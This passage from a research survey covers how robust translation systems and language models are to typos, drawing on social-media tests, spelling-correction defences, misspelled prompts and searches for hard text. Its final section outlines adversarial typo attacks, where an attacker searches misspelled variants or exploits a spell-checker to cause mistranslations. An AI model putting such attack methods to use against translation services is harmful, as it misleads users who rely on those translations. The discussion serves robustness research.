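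That leaves the training data as the most plausible cause, though nobody has isolated its effect. A model trained on billions of web pages is exposed to many real typos in contexts that make the intended word obvious. If so, models should handle real typos better than unnatural ones, and two later studies, described below, found that they mostly do. A proper test would train two otherwise identical models, one on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with its typos corrected.

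### Social media posts

Real posts contain far fewer typos than these tests. In the Reddit collection that Karpukhin and colleagues also used, about 2.18% of the English words are misspelled. These are the COMET scores on it, before and after further training on posts from the same collection:

| System | English to French | After further training | French to English | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
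| OPUS | 77.51 | 79.37 | 80.07 | 81.67 |
| NLLB | 79.20 | 80.85 | 80.70 | 82.60 |
| Tower | 80.65 | – | 82.80 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.33 | – | 84.72 | – |

The systems rank in the same order as for swaps in English-German, but the gaps are small. After a little further training, OPUS scores slightly higher in English-French than NLLB does without it.

The slopes suggest that typos in 2.18% of the words would lower OPUS's English-French score by about 1.5 COMET points and GPT-3.5's by about 0.1. GPT-3.5 leads OPUS by 1.1 points on the clean FLORES sentences and by 3.8 on Reddit posts, so typos could account for about half of the increase. They can't explain why GPT-3.5 itself scores 7.5 points lower on Reddit than on FLORES. Most of that difference must come from slang, unusual topics and differences between the two sets of reference translations.

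The Reddit posts have no corrected versions, so the effect of the errors can't be separated from the effect of the subject matter. For that purpose Peters and Martins turned to a collection of posts, mostly from Twitter, in which people had put 7% to 9% of the words into standard form. It has no reference translations, so they used COMET-Kiwi. They translated the original post and the corrected post, and measured the difference in estimated quality:

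$$\Delta QE = QE(x_c, y_c) - QE(x_c, y_n)$$

Here $x_c$ is the corrected post, $y_c$ is its translation, and $y_n$ is the translation of the original post. Both translations are compared with the corrected post, so a high value means the errors made the translation worse.

| System | English to German | German to English | English to Spanish | Spanish to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 6.54 | 4.04 | 4.51 | 2.80 |
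| NLLB | 2.73 | 2.70 | 2.16 | 2.39 |
| Tower | 1.74 | 2.18 | 1.50 | 1.98 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.15 | 1.32 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The larger systems again lose less on the posts, but their lead is smaller than on random typos. In English-German, OPUS lost 19 times as much as GPT-3.5 from swaps and 9 times as much from keyboard typos, but less than 6 times as much on the posts. The two scores are not on quite the same scale, but a smaller gap on the posts makes sense, because a model that can read *probelm* as *problem* may still not know what a German teenager's abbreviation stands for. Results for random typos therefore probably exaggerate how much more robust the larger models are in ordinary use.

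### Correcting the spelling first

A simpler defence is to correct the text before translating it, without changing the translation model. This works with any system, including commercial ones, but the model cannot recover a word that the corrector has wrongly changed.

Belinkov and Bisk tried this with Google's products in their original study. They put natural errors into the TED talks, ran the text through Google's spell-checker, accepted its first suggestion for every mistake it detected, and then used Google Translate. The BLEU scores were:

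| Source language | Clean | With errors | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

Spelling correction recovered about 18% of the lost score in French and 32% in German, but made the Czech translations slightly worse. The spell-checker often had only one suggestion in French and German, while in Czech it often listed many possible word forms, and the first was frequently wrong. Belinkov and Bisk concluded that existing tools could not easily deal with natural errors.

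Correctors have improved since then. Peters and Martins tested two for English. JamSpell is a small program that judges each word by sequences of three words and processes more than 10,000 words a second on a laptop. The other is mT5-Large, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters that they trained to correct spelling. It takes much more of the sentence into account but is far slower, and it sometimes invents text. The table gives the chrF similarity to the clean text when every word contains a typo:

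| Typo in every word | Uncorrected | JamSpell | mT5-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters | 40.0 | 75.5 | 85.8 |
| Missing letter | 47.0 | 63.5 | 83.2 |
| Repeated letter | 68.2 | 91.7 | 95.0 |
| Neighbouring key | 45.7 | 78.0 | 87.9 |

Missing letters are the hardest errors to correct, especially for JamSpell, and they were common among the natural German errors. The mT5 results are somewhat favourable because the researchers chose the version that did best on misspelled FLORES text, though on different sentences from those in the test.

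Correcting spelling with mT5 raised OPUS's English-French score by more than 40 COMET points when at least half of the words had typos. NLLB and Tower gained less, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with correction than without it. On clean text, mT5 never lowered scores by more than 0.11 points, and JamSpell never lowered them by more than half a point.

Whether correction is worthwhile therefore depends on the translation model as well as on the text. Based on the slopes for English-French swaps, misspelling 1% of the words lowers the score by 0.71 points for OPUS and only 0.045 for GPT-3.5. If a corrector lowers the score on clean text by 0.4 points and repairs half of the damage from typos, it improves the overall score for OPUS once about 1.1% of the words have typos. For GPT-3.5, the threshold is about 18%, a rate that hardly anyone reaches.

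On the Reddit posts, correction made every system worse:

| English-French source | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 77.51 | 79.20 | 80.65 | 81.33 |
| JamSpell | 76.42 | 78.09 | 79.17 | 79.68 |
| mT5-Large | 76.41 | 77.88 | 79.34 | 80.16 |
| Best of the three for each sentence | 78.65 | 80.11 | 81.59 | 82.16 |

Neither corrector was trained on social media posts, where names, slang and deliberate spellings may look like errors. Because only about 2% of the words were misspelled, the correctors had few errors to fix and many correct words they could change by mistake.

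Individual translations varied much more than the averages suggest. With Tower as the translator, mT5 improved 29.2% of the translations and made 34.5% worse. JamSpell affected fewer, improving 9.4% and making 23.8% worse. Always picking the best of the three versions would raise every system's score by about 1 point, as the last row shows, but this requires a reference translation, which a real service doesn't have. For OPUS and NLLB, further training on Reddit posts worked better than this ideal choice.

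Spelling correction has thus become less useful as translation models have improved. It still makes sense for a small model that receives badly typed text, for instance on a device that can't run a larger one. A service built on a large model would do better not to correct ordinary text.

### Newer language models

Zhao and colleagues tested more recent open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, with about 1 to 13 billion parameters, on five tasks: translation, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, two sets of multiple-choice questions, and school mathematics. We can infer little about translation from their average results across tasks, because typos harmed performance far more in mathematics than in most other tasks.

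For Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, they compared three sources of typos: random edits, their own generator of lifelike typos, and real errors from Wikipedia's edit history. These are the translation scores, where higher is better:

| Typos per 100 words | Random edits | Lifelike typos | Wikipedia errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35.47 | 35.35 | 35.20 |
| 40 | 30.16 | 31.39 | 28.12 |
| 70 | 24.21 | 29.68 | 22.47 |

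At 10 typos per 100 words, which is already careless typing, it makes no real difference whether the typos are lifelike or random. At 70, the model handles lifelike typos much better. Zhao and colleagues suggest that its training text contained similar typos, which supports the idea that web data makes models robust.

But the real errors do the most harm, which seems to contradict this explanation. They do so partly because the Wikipedia collection also includes edits that replaced a word with one of a different meaning. No translator could recover the original from such an edit, so the last column includes both model failures and changes to the source. The lifelike typos, by contrast, are cleaner than real writing because the generator leaves numbers alone and never deliberately produces phonetic spellings.

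Larger models were not always more robust in this study either. With 10 typos per 100 words, the average relative loss across all tasks fell from 9.9% for the smallest Gemma model to 3.7% for the largest. For Qwen, it was 5.7% for both the smallest and largest models and 8.2% for the middle one. Adding more worked examples to the prompt raised the models' scores but did not reduce the loss from typos.

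The Gemma models also coped better with misspelled English than with misspelled text in other languages. Tower shows the same pattern, with slopes for swaps of −19.42 from English into German and −28.54 from German into English. The pattern does not hold for NLLB, which learned from translations in 202 languages instead of mostly English text and has slopes of −22.45 and −18.20. Typos in Bengali or Arabic may therefore harm translations much more than tests on English suggest.

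When a language model translates, the instruction can contain typos as well as the source text. Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, left the source text clean and misspelled the instruction, as in "Tranzlate dhiss". They tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on three language pairs.

Spelling errors in the instructions lowered the scores more than clumsy or simplified phrasing did, but the translations themselves usually changed little. The models more often added comments, repeated the source sentence or answered in the wrong language, and the automatic scores penalised some of this. GPT-4o-mini was an exception, since a lower score more often meant a worse translation. The choice between correctly spelled instructions mattered more than most realistic errors.

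Schmidtová and colleagues then made the instructions illegible, with openings like "Reaajaky fgo trormm". The models often still translated correctly, presumably because the two language names and the source sentence were intact, and text in that form is common in training data. This is reassuring for users who mistype their instructions, but it does not measure how well the same models translate a misspelled source. The instruction only has to indicate the task, while every word of the source may matter to the translation.

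### Difficult text without typos

By 2025, many systems had nearly identical scores on the standard test sets. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi et al., 2025), which reports on the field's main annual competition, describes a move to harder tests, with more complex source texts and a method for selecting difficult ones. The *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) goes further by including only items that are difficult for all but at most two of the models listed. It scores 29 models by the share of items on which the translation passes every rule written for that item. Contributors were not shown 19 of these models while writing the items, so the items are not difficult only for the models they could try.

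Programs can also search for difficult text, using some of the same methods as the character attacks. Kalikman and colleagues used gradients and a beam of 50 texts. The gradients came from Sentinel rather than from a translation model. Sentinel predicts from the source text alone how well systems will translate it.

The search has two stages. The first replaces words and parts of words to make the predicted quality as low as possible, which usually produces nonsense. The second replaces more of them to make the text fluent again. In one case the search started from "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today". After the first stage the text began "bone sensitive shopping duo", and after the second it was "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today".

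Sentinel rated this final sentence as much harder to translate than the original, though it is unclear why a translator would find it difficult. The search may partly have found sentences whose difficulty Sentinel overestimates. But the texts also lowered independent scores for all three translation systems tested, including strong recent ones. On xCOMET, where a perfect translation scores 1, average scores fell by 0.13 for NLLB, 0.11 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.09 for TranslateGemma.

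The mistakes partly resemble those caused by typos. One altered sentence said that certain methods "will not mince to people" with diabetes. NLLB's German translation said that the methods were not helpful, replacing "mince" with something that fitted the context. In another sentence, NLLB left out the word *joist*, which made no sense there. It is unclear what a correct translation of such sentences would be. People rated the altered texts 2.4 out of 5 for grammar, compared with 4.0 for the originals, while the rating of NLLB's translations fell only from 3.8 to 3.4. Much of the difficulty may therefore come from the altered English.

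The rewrites by Zogaj and colleagues are better evidence of weaknesses in the translation models. They trained their rewriting model by reinforcement learning. A newspaper line about Meghan selling "poshness to the little people" became one about "slumming it with the common folk". Ten native speakers of German rated the originals, the rewrites and their translations on a scale from 1 to 100:

| Text | Grammar | Naturalness | Quality of the German translation |
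|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.75 | 67.10 | 56.51 |
| Rewrite before training | 74.79 | 64.43 | 57.56 |
| Rewrite after training | 67.13 | 60.01 | 41.29 |

Translation quality fell by 15 points, while grammar fell by less than 3 and naturalness by 7. The rewriting model had been rewarded only for bad translations into Italian, so the effect carried over to a new target language, German. But NLLB, which produced the German translations, was one of the models it had learned from, along with OPUS models. The experiment did not include a large language model, which might handle idioms better.

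Zogaj and colleagues also tried using Sentinel for the reward. The resulting rewrites had a low Sentinel score, but their average COMET score was 0.66, slightly above the original sentences' 0.63. So a predictor of difficulty can be a poor substitute for running the translation models.

These methods test whether a system can translate idioms, rare words and odd combinations of words, while character edits test whether it can recognise an altered word that a reader would still recognise. A system can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other, and a spell-checker helps only with character edits.

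### Typos chosen to do harm

These tests of larger models all used typos that were random or copied from real writing, whereas Ebrahimi and colleagues chose typos for their effect on charCNN. The results therefore show how much damage the average typo does, but not how much the worst one can do.

The difference between accidental typos and an attacker's can be large. Suppose that 1% of the possible typos in a sentence would cause a serious mistranslation. A single accidental typo would have a 1% chance of causing one, so an average score would hardly change. An attacker who tries 200 different typos would have about an 87% chance of finding at least one that causes a serious mistranslation, if the attempts are independent. In practice, some sentences would have many such typos and others none, but the attacker can choose the sentence.

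Skilled attackers may also have a bigger advantage over random edits when the model is robust. Random edits to every word had already ruined the 2018 models' translations, so using gradients to choose the edits could do little further damage. With GPT-3.5, random swaps in every English word lowered the score for translation into German by only about 4 points from 88, which leaves much more room for carefully chosen edits to do more damage.

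Such a test would be feasible. The gradient estimate works poorly for characters in subword models, but an attacker can translate many misspelled versions of each sentence and keep the most damaging one, which is practical with an open model such as NLLB. The 2025 attack on commercial translators needed at most five queries per sentence once it had collected some translations, but it replaced words with synonyms, and the invisible-character attacks exploited how computers store text. Neither shows how well a current system resists a few visible typos.

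Correcting the spelling first would not necessarily stop this kind of attack. The attacker could test the corrector and the translation model together and look for a typo that the corrector turns into the wrong word. The translation model would then receive a correctly spelled sentence with a different meaning and no sign that the author had written something else.
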